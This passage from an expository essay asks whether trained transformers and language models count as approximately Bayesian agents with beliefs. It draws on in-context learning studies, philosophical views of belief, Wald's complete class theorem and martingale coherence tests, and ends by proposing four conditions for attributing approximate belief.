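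Raventós and colleagues called the behaviour past the threshold non-Bayesian because it doesn't match the training prior. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that it is better to ask which assumptions would make it Bayesian. They call the fixed-set predictor M, for memorizing, and the predictor for the broader distribution G, for generalizing. They trained transformers on three kinds of task: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression, and classifying noisy items into two groups.

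To place a network between the two references, they use a relative distance. With d for the distance between two sets of forecasts,

relative distance = ½ + [d(network, G) − d(network, M)] ÷ [2 d(G, M)]

This is 0 for a network that matches G and 1 for one that matches M. Suppose d is the absolute difference between two forecasts, and G forecasts 0.67, M forecasts 0.80 and the network forecasts 0.70. The relative distance is then ½ + (0.03 − 0.10)/0.26, or 0.23. A network that forecasts 0.60 is further from G but gets exactly 0, the same as a perfect match. The measure shows which reference is closer but not whether either one is close, so it has to be reported with the absolute distances, as Wurgaft and colleagues do.

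They then model the network's forecast as a weighted average of the forecasts of M and G. The weight on M is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), with

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the average amount by which M beats G on the training data, and ΔK is a penalty for M's greater complexity. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compress each predictor's program and stored data with four compressors, take the smallest file size, and raise it to a power β. ΔK is the difference between the results for M and G, multiplied by ln 2.

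Suppose, as a made-up example, that the penalty is 20, α is ½, and the first term has reached 10 after 10,000 steps. Then η is −10, and the network behaves almost entirely like G. The first term grows with the square root of N, so it equals the penalty at 40,000 steps, where M and G have equal weight. By 90,000 steps it is 30, and the network behaves almost entirely like M. If the penalty were twice as large, the crossover would come at 160,000 steps. In this account, a network with many training tasks generalizes because memorizing them all is complex, and the extra accuracy is too small to outweigh that complexity within the training time.

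The model fits very well. In linear regression, it explains 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on average (R² = 0.97). Average agreement in classification is 0.92, and average rank correlation for the urns is 0.97. In all three settings, the model's weight on M correlates with the relative distance at 0.98 or 0.99.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to the transformers' own forecasts, separately for each of 72 groups of 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. They used 80% of the combinations of task number and training time for fitting and kept the rest for testing. Three parameters are few for so many forecasts, but the model isn't a reference that the task distribution fixes in advance. In three of the classification groups, they also multiplied the estimated size of G's program by 5, because the original estimate gave too little weight to memorizing.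 The model leaves out the earliest part of training, when neither M nor G describes the network well. Two sets of forecasts can also have a high rank correlation without being equal, because it measures only how similar their order is.

The two papers report different results past the threshold, but both can be true. Raventós and colleagues found that further training brought the network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that their networks approached both references, but M faster, so the relative distance moved towards M. For example, if G and M are 0.15 apart, and the network's distance to G falls from 0.10 to 0.06 while its distance to M falls from 0.20 to 0.14, the network is closer to G than before, but its relative distance has risen from 0.17 to 0.23.

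Whether such a network would eventually memorize its tasks is less certain. The main examples in the rebuttal have 256 and 512 tasks, far fewer than the 16,384 to 32,768 at which Raventós and colleagues placed the threshold for their larger network. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the switch to memorization at every number of tasks they examined, but acknowledge that it may take very long training.

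The choice of reference depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The gap to M shows how far the network is from the lowest possible loss on its training tasks, and the gap to G shows how well it will predict new tasks from the same source. A small gap to the fitted mixture of M and G shows neither, because the mixture's weights come partly from the network under test.

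## When does a small gap justify saying that an agent has approximate beliefs?

Suppose a network has learned the coin task, and its forecasts stay within a percentage point of Laplace's rule. After eight heads in ten tosses, it gives heads a probability of about 0.75. The small gap shows that its outputs are close to a Bayesian agent's, but this may not be enough to say that it believes, even approximately, that the coin favours heads. A belief is usually a state that concerns some fact about the world, changes with evidence and guides behaviour. Philosophers disagree about how much of this an observer has to establish before attributing one.

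### Three views of belief

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argued that we can predict many systems by working out which beliefs and goals they ought to have in their situation and expecting them to act accordingly. He held that if this works reliably and widely for a system, the system has those beliefs, whatever its internal structure. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he responded to the objection that such beliefs are useful fictions by arguing that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it. A striped picture with some random specks still qualifies, because a description of the stripes plus a list of the specks is shorter than a list of every dot. On this view, an agent with a small gap has approximate beliefs, because the gap is noise in a real Bayesian pattern.

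Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more. They look for a representation inside a language model and call it belief-like to the degree that it meets four requirements:

- **Accuracy:** what an observer decodes from it is mostly true, on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the decoded beliefs are consistent and survive rephrasing.
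- **Uniformity:** the same decoding method works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation to produce its output.

A representation can meet one requirement by accident. An earlier team trained decoders for accuracy alone, and the decoders classified common facts correctly over 80% of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with negations, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

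Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief require no internal representation. They look inside language models for practical reasons. A model can't collect on a bet and does little except produce text, but researchers can inspect and alter everything inside it. The point about limited behaviour has weakened since 2024, because language models now work as agents. The button and lever games show how much their choices can reveal.

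The obvious candidate for a Bayesian agent's beliefs is an internal state that carries the posterior or a sufficient statistic. Decoding such a state is not enough to show that the agent has beliefs, because it can be decoded even from untrained networks. Chlon and colleagues therefore also tested whether the model Qwen2.5-7B uses the state. They took pairs of prompts with different counts of 0s and 1s, copied a small part of the network's activity from the first prompt into the second, and measured how far the second prompt's forecast moved towards the first's. Copying the part they had identified as carrying the counts moved the forecast 85% to 88% of the way, while copying random parts of the same size moved it about 5% in the wrong direction. This is good evidence that the model uses a running summary of the sequence to make its forecast.

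The two views can disagree about the same agent. De Vries (2026) finds in *Approximate Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that recurrent networks trained to adapt to new tasks do not properly capture Bayesian uncertainty, which remains obscured in their activations. If such a network acts well, Dennett would grant it beliefs, but Herrmann and Levinstein would hesitate, because a representation that nobody can interpret doesn't do what they want beliefs to do.

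A third position leaves open whether the agent has beliefs and treats "the network acts as if it were Bayesian" as only a summary of behaviour. Milton Friedman argued similarly in 1953 that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he calculates the physics, without supposing that he really does. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) use a definition of this kind in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*. A transformer counts as a posterior sampler if some prior, together with a fixed rule for acting on each task, reproduces its action probabilities, even if it doesn't infer the task or store a posterior.

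On the "as if" view, saying that an agent has approximate beliefs only summarises what the evaluator measured, and very different mechanisms could produce the same forecasts. The summary gives no reason to expect anything on histories outside the test, so someone who uses a small gap to predict what a network will do on new histories is assuming more than the summary supports.

### Optimal for some prior

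On any of these views, low regret alone can't establish that an agent has beliefs. In the two-pull task with a safe lever, an agent that always pulls the safe lever earns over 99% of the optimal reward without using a single observation. Its policy is exactly optimal under a Beta(2, 2) prior, but a theorem that Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s shows why this isn't enough to credit the agent with unusual beliefs.

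One decision rule dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A rule is admissible if no rule dominates it. Wald's complete class theorem implies that if there are finitely many tasks and agents may randomise, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

Suppose an agent sees one toss and must say whether the coin has a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. There are four rules that don't randomise:

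| Rule | Errors if bias is 0.2 | Errors if bias is 0.8 | Optimal if the prior probability of 0.2 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say 0.2 | 0% | 100% | at least 0.8 |
| Say 0.8 after heads, 0.2 after tails | 20% | 20% | from 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Always say 0.8 | 100% | 0% | at most 0.2 |
| Say 0.2 after heads, 0.8 after tails | 80% | 80% | never |

Three of the four rules are Bayes-optimal for some prior, including two that ignore the toss. The theorem rules out only the fourth, perverse rule.

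In the proof, each rule is a point whose coordinates are its two error rates. Randomising between rules fills in the area between the points, so the region of achievable error rates is convex. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge of that region, so we can draw a line through its point with the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives the prior odds for which the rule is optimal.

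With infinitely many tasks, the theorem needs further conditions, and some admissible rules are only limits of Bayes-optimal ones. For example, when readings are normally distributed, their plain average is an admissible estimate of the mean under squared error, but it is Bayes-optimal only in the limit as the prior becomes flatter.

For predictors, optimality for some prior is even easier to achieve, because any network that forecasts sequences has it, however bad its forecasts are. In one such prior, each possible sequence is a separate task that generates that sequence with certainty, and the prior probability of each task is the probability that the network gives to its sequence. The Bayes-optimal predictor for this prior is the network itself, so its gap is exactly zero.

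The claim that an agent is close to Bayes-optimal is informative only if the evaluator chooses the prior before looking at the agent's behaviour. In meta-training, the distribution of training tasks supplies that prior. For a general-purpose language model, an evaluator who searches for a prior that fits the model's behaviour will tend to find one.

### What would the belief be about?

Even an exact match with a prior chosen in advance leaves the content of the belief open. Consider two agents predicting a coin. One starts with a uniform prior over all biases. The other is certain that the bias is either 0.211 or 0.789, and thinks these equally likely. Their forecasts of heads are:

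| History | Uniform prior | Only 0.211 or 0.789 |
|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One head | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Two heads | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| One head, one tail | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Three heads | 0.800 | 0.778 |

The two agents agree exactly on every history of up to two tosses, and they would make identical choices in a two-pull task. In general, forecasts for the first n tosses depend only on the averages of θ, θ², ..., θⁿ under the prior, and many priors share those averages.

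Longer histories can separate beliefs that produce similar forecasts over short ones. Aswadi and colleagues therefore estimate a network's implied posterior from long runs of its own forecasts. For a transformer trained on coins with uniformly drawn biases, the estimate after 5 heads in 32 tosses closely followed the correct posterior, and the estimate from an empty history recovered the uniform prior. In a task with twelve symbols, the estimates also showed the shift from memorizing to generalizing as the number of training tasks grew. The ordinary comparison of forecasts did not show this shift at the length they tested.

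Some ambiguity remains however long the sequence is. Pólya's urn starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". After each draw, the experimenter returns the ball and adds another of the same kind. The urn has no hidden bias, and the probability of heads after h heads in n draws is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. An agent that tracks the contents of the urn therefore gives the same forecast, after every possible history, as an agent with a posterior over a coin's bias.

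The coin and the urn would respond differently to an intervention, however. Suppose the experimenter openly fixes the first result as heads. For the coin, this means placing it heads up by hand, which reveals nothing about its bias, so the forecast for the next toss stays at ½. For the urn, it means choosing a "heads" ball and adding another like it, so the forecast rises to ⅔. A network that has never received information about interventions may have no forecast for this case, and then there is little basis for saying that its belief is about a bias rather than an urn. Dennett accepts that two ways of ascribing beliefs could predict a system equally well, with no further fact to decide between them.

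A more extreme challenge comes from Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. The equivalent for coin tosses is a table with one prediction for every possible history. For twenty tosses it needs 1,048,575 entries. If Laplace's rule supplied them, the table's gap is zero, even though it never updates anything.

One reply is that large tables of this kind can't exist. For 256 tosses, the table would need about 10⁷⁷ entries, more than any network can store. A network that forecasts well over so many histories must be using some regularity, and for coins the useful regularity is in the counts of heads and tails. A table arranged by counts needs only 210 entries for twenty tosses. An agent that updates the counts and uses them to look up its forecast has a state that carries the posterior and guides its output, so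 on Herrmann and Levinstein's view, its use of a table doesn't count against saying that it has approximate beliefs.

A defender of Dennett can also accept the conclusion and say that the full table has beliefs, or that its designer's beliefs explain its success. I find this less convincing for an evaluator's purposes, because the table is useless once the coin's prior or the length of the sequence changes. The size argument is more useful because it turns the objection into a measurable comparison between how many different histories the agent handles and what it could have stored.

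### Testing coherence without a known optimum

For most language models, nobody can compute the optimum. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, instead test whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another in the way a Bayesian agent's must be. They use the martingale property, which requires that, given the same history, the forecast for the next observation equal the forecast for any later one.

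After one head, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of ⅔ on the second toss. Averaging over the two possible outcomes of that toss gives heads the same probability on the third, since ⅔ × ¾ + ⅓ × ½ = ⅔. Imagined tosses contain no evidence about the coin, so imagining them shouldn't change the forecast on average. Falck and colleagues call a violation of this condition an "introspective hallucination", because the model changes its prediction just by querying itself.

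The martingale property applies when observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin. De Finetti's theorem links exchangeability to Bayesian inference by showing that the probabilities of any infinite exchangeable sequence are those of independent draws from an unknown distribution, averaged over a prior. Exchangeability implies the martingale property, so a model that violates the property can't be doing Bayesian inference about a fixed coin under any prior.

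Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and had each model generate many continuations. They compared the continuations with a 95% interval from a Bayesian predictor. Continuations of 25 tosses mostly fell within the interval, with GPT-4 the main exception, while continuations of 100 tosses fell outside it more often. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated even on short continuations. They concluded that these models' in-context learning is not Bayesian.

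Long continuations are a harsh test, as noted in the paper. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will go wrong at least once in 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss continuations. Failures on short continuations are therefore stronger evidence than failures on long ones.

A model can also fail the test and still be Bayesian. For the four-toss coin from earlier, which may change at hidden times, the exact Bayes-optimal forecast after one head is 0.688 for the second toss but 0.625 for the third, because the coin is more likely to have changed by then. The Bayes-optimal predictor therefore violates the martingale property even though its gap is zero. A language model trained on text full of drifting sequences could fail for the same reason. Conversely, a predictor that always forecasts ½ passes the test perfectly without learning anything from the tosses.

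### Replies and extensions

Chlon and colleagues accept that the failures rule out exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, but argue that the relevant question is how much they increase log loss. After 256 symbols, the forecasts of Qwen2.5-7B and its 14-billion-parameter version were 0.020 and 0.011 bits from the Bayesian forecast for a coin (with 1% of a uniform forecast mixed in).

Those small gaps are little evidence of belief at that length. When Chlon and colleagues averaged the smaller model's forecasts over different orders of the same symbols, the result was 0.002 bits from the Bayesian forecast and almost exactly as far from the raw frequency. After four symbols, the average was 0.011 bits from the Bayesian forecast and 0.145 from the raw frequency, so the evidence that the model allows for uncertainty comes mainly from the short histories.

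Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B the same question repeatedly, showing it its earlier answers each time. Its average answer probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five independently drawn answers greatly reduced the drift.

A settled distribution can still be a poor one. On a set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% when Kim and colleagues used the distribution from repeated answering. With the five starting answers, accuracy returned to 78%, but one common measure of calibration error rose from 0.127 to 0.197. They conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't guarantee well-calibrated probabilities.

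Chen and colleagues extended the approach to agents by training transformers on lever tasks and comparing them with Thompson sampling, which draws a task from the posterior and takes the best action for that task. One test changed the history without changing its sufficient statistic, for example by sorting the pulls from lowest to highest reward. This would not affect a posterior sampler's action probabilities, but it changed every network's. Two versions that also predicted rewards failed nearly all the martingale tests, even though one closely matched Thompson sampling's performance on levers with normally distributed rewards.

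Networks modified to ignore the order of past observations passed the sorting test by design, but they still failed the martingale tests, and they failed when the researchers replaced individual rewards while keeping each lever's total the same. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) explains why ignoring the order of past observations is not enough for exchangeability. Suppose a predictor gives probability 0.9 to whichever side of a coin has come up more often, and ½ after a tie. It ignores order, but after one head its probability of heads is 0.9 for the second toss and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 for the third, whereas exchangeability requires the two to be equal.

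Chen and colleagues' results are strong evidence against exact posterior sampling but much weaker evidence against approximate posterior sampling. With 5,000 samples per test, even a tiny consistent difference gives a very small p-value, and theirs were often below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Histories of fifty or more pulls sorted by reward would also almost never occur in training. The networks may therefore be near-optimal on ordinary histories and still lack the stable response to evidence that a belief would provide.

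### What can "approximate" mean?

"Approximately Bayesian" can mean that the agent's error is small on average, which a gap or regret measures. It can also mean that the agent closely matches the Bayesian answer on some range of histories. The language models that stayed coherent for 25 tosses but not for 100 had limited coherence in this second sense, and they would have been more coherent if the range had been wider.

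A third meaning of "approximate beliefs" is that the agent follows a Bayesian model with a specified distortion. Falck and colleagues compared the language models' uncertainty with "fractional" posteriors, which underweight every observation by the same factor, like the tempered posteriors described earlier. As the number of tosses grew, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 became certain more slowly than an exact Bayesian would. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few tosses.

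Identifying a specific distortion is more useful than measuring the size of an error, because it predicts which mistakes the agent will make. But with enough adjustable parameters, a distorted Bayesian model can fit almost anything, so it needs to be tested on new data. Guiomar and colleagues did this for their model of memory and decisiveness in the button game. For all 38 players and settings, it predicted held-out choices better than a baseline that used only how often the player chose each button. Games simulated from the fitted model also reproduced the players' inference losses well (correlation 0.95) and their sampling losses less well (0.75). Because the baseline doesn't use the evidence in the game, beating it shows that the players' choices depend on that evidence, but doesn't show that they depend on it in a Bayesian way.

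In her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel argues that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can benefit from breaking them less, even if they never follow them perfectly, provided that they improve in the right direction.

Suppose someone gives probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. They would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it doesn't, so they would lose 20 cents either way. Lowering both probabilities to 0.55 halves this certain loss. It also improves accuracy, because the sum of squared errors falls from 0.52 to 0.505 whether or not it rains. Lowering both to 0.5 makes the probabilities coherent and reduces the error to 0.50. Changing them to 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain would also make them coherent, but the error would be 1.62 if it stayed dry.

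The gap to Bayes already links distance to benefit in this way, since each bit of the gap is a bit of expected log loss under the chosen prior. Violations of the martingale property lack this link until someone works out how much loss they cause, as Chlon and colleagues do for changes of order. A network could become more coherent while forecasting worse, by ignoring its evidence and always forecasting ½.

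### Four conditions for approximate belief

Together, these arguments support four conditions. This is a synthesis, and none of the works above proposes the full list.

1. The evaluator fixes the prior before examining the agent's behaviour.
2. The agent does better than the best belief-free rival, meaning one that ignores the history or acts on a single best guess as if it were certain.
3. The agent agrees with the Bayesian answer on histories where uncertainty makes a difference, even if they are rare.
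4. The Bayesian account correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the source of the data or the agent's internal state.

The first condition addresses the problem raised by the complete class theorem, the second addresses the memoryless policy, and the third addresses priors that agree on most histories. The fourth helps to establish what the belief is about. On Dennett's view, changing the data would be enough, but Herrmann and Levinstein also require that the agent use its internal state, and testing this means changing that state as well.

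The second condition doesn't require a small gap. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B four points from a noisy straight line and compared its forecast for the next digit with two references. One was the full Bayesian forecast, which is less certain where the data provide little information about the line. The other used only the best-fitting line. The model's forecast was 0.77 bits from the Bayesian one, which is a large gap, but 1.43 bits from the single-line one. It was closer to the Bayesian forecast in 95% of cases, so the model did allow for uncertainty about the line, though not very accurately.

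The two-layer network that Feder and Urbanke trained on known pairs meets the first condition, because they fixed the prior when generating the training data. It also stays close to informed Bayes, the Bayes-optimal predictor for that prior, when the source changes. In a version of the permuted-labels test with less concentrated transition tables, the network's regret was 1.040 bits, compared with 1.039 for informed Bayes.

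These tests support the claim that the network treats each token as two separate values, but they don't establish that it keeps track of its uncertainty about the transition tables. A model that read the pairs correctly and estimated each table from smoothed frequencies would eventually lose the same amount after the labels changed. The posterior matters most early in the sequence, when there is little data for each row of the tables, and the network is also furthest from informed Bayes at that stage. The third condition is therefore only partly met, and the second remains open until someone compares the network with the smoothed-frequency model.

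GPT-OSS 20B at high reasoning effort played the button game, in which one of four buttons is more likely to show red. The rules of the game fix the prior. For the second condition, a natural rival to Bayes' rule is to pick the button with the highest share of reds, however few times the player has pressed it. The model described this rule in its reasoning during one game. Most games don't distinguish it from Bayes' rule, so a low inference loss is not enough to exclude it.

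The third condition matters most when the player's favourite button is unavailable, because the player then needs to know how likely the others are. The models that reasoned at length departed from the optimal rule in their presses more than people did, especially in this situation. This suggests that these models don't reliably use a full set of probabilities to choose their presses, even when they identify the most likely button well at the end.

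Evidence for the fourth condition is only suggestive. In one game, the Bayesian posterior switched from favouring button C to favouring button A around round 11. At high effort, the model's internal activity moved away from the pattern associated with C at round 12 and settled near the one for A from round 14. At low effort, it stayed near C throughout, as the fitted model predicted. Guiomar and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they did not test whether altering the activity would change the model's choice. The results so far support saying that the model's final answers respond to evidence roughly as a Bayesian agent's would, but not that it holds an approximate posterior and acts on it.
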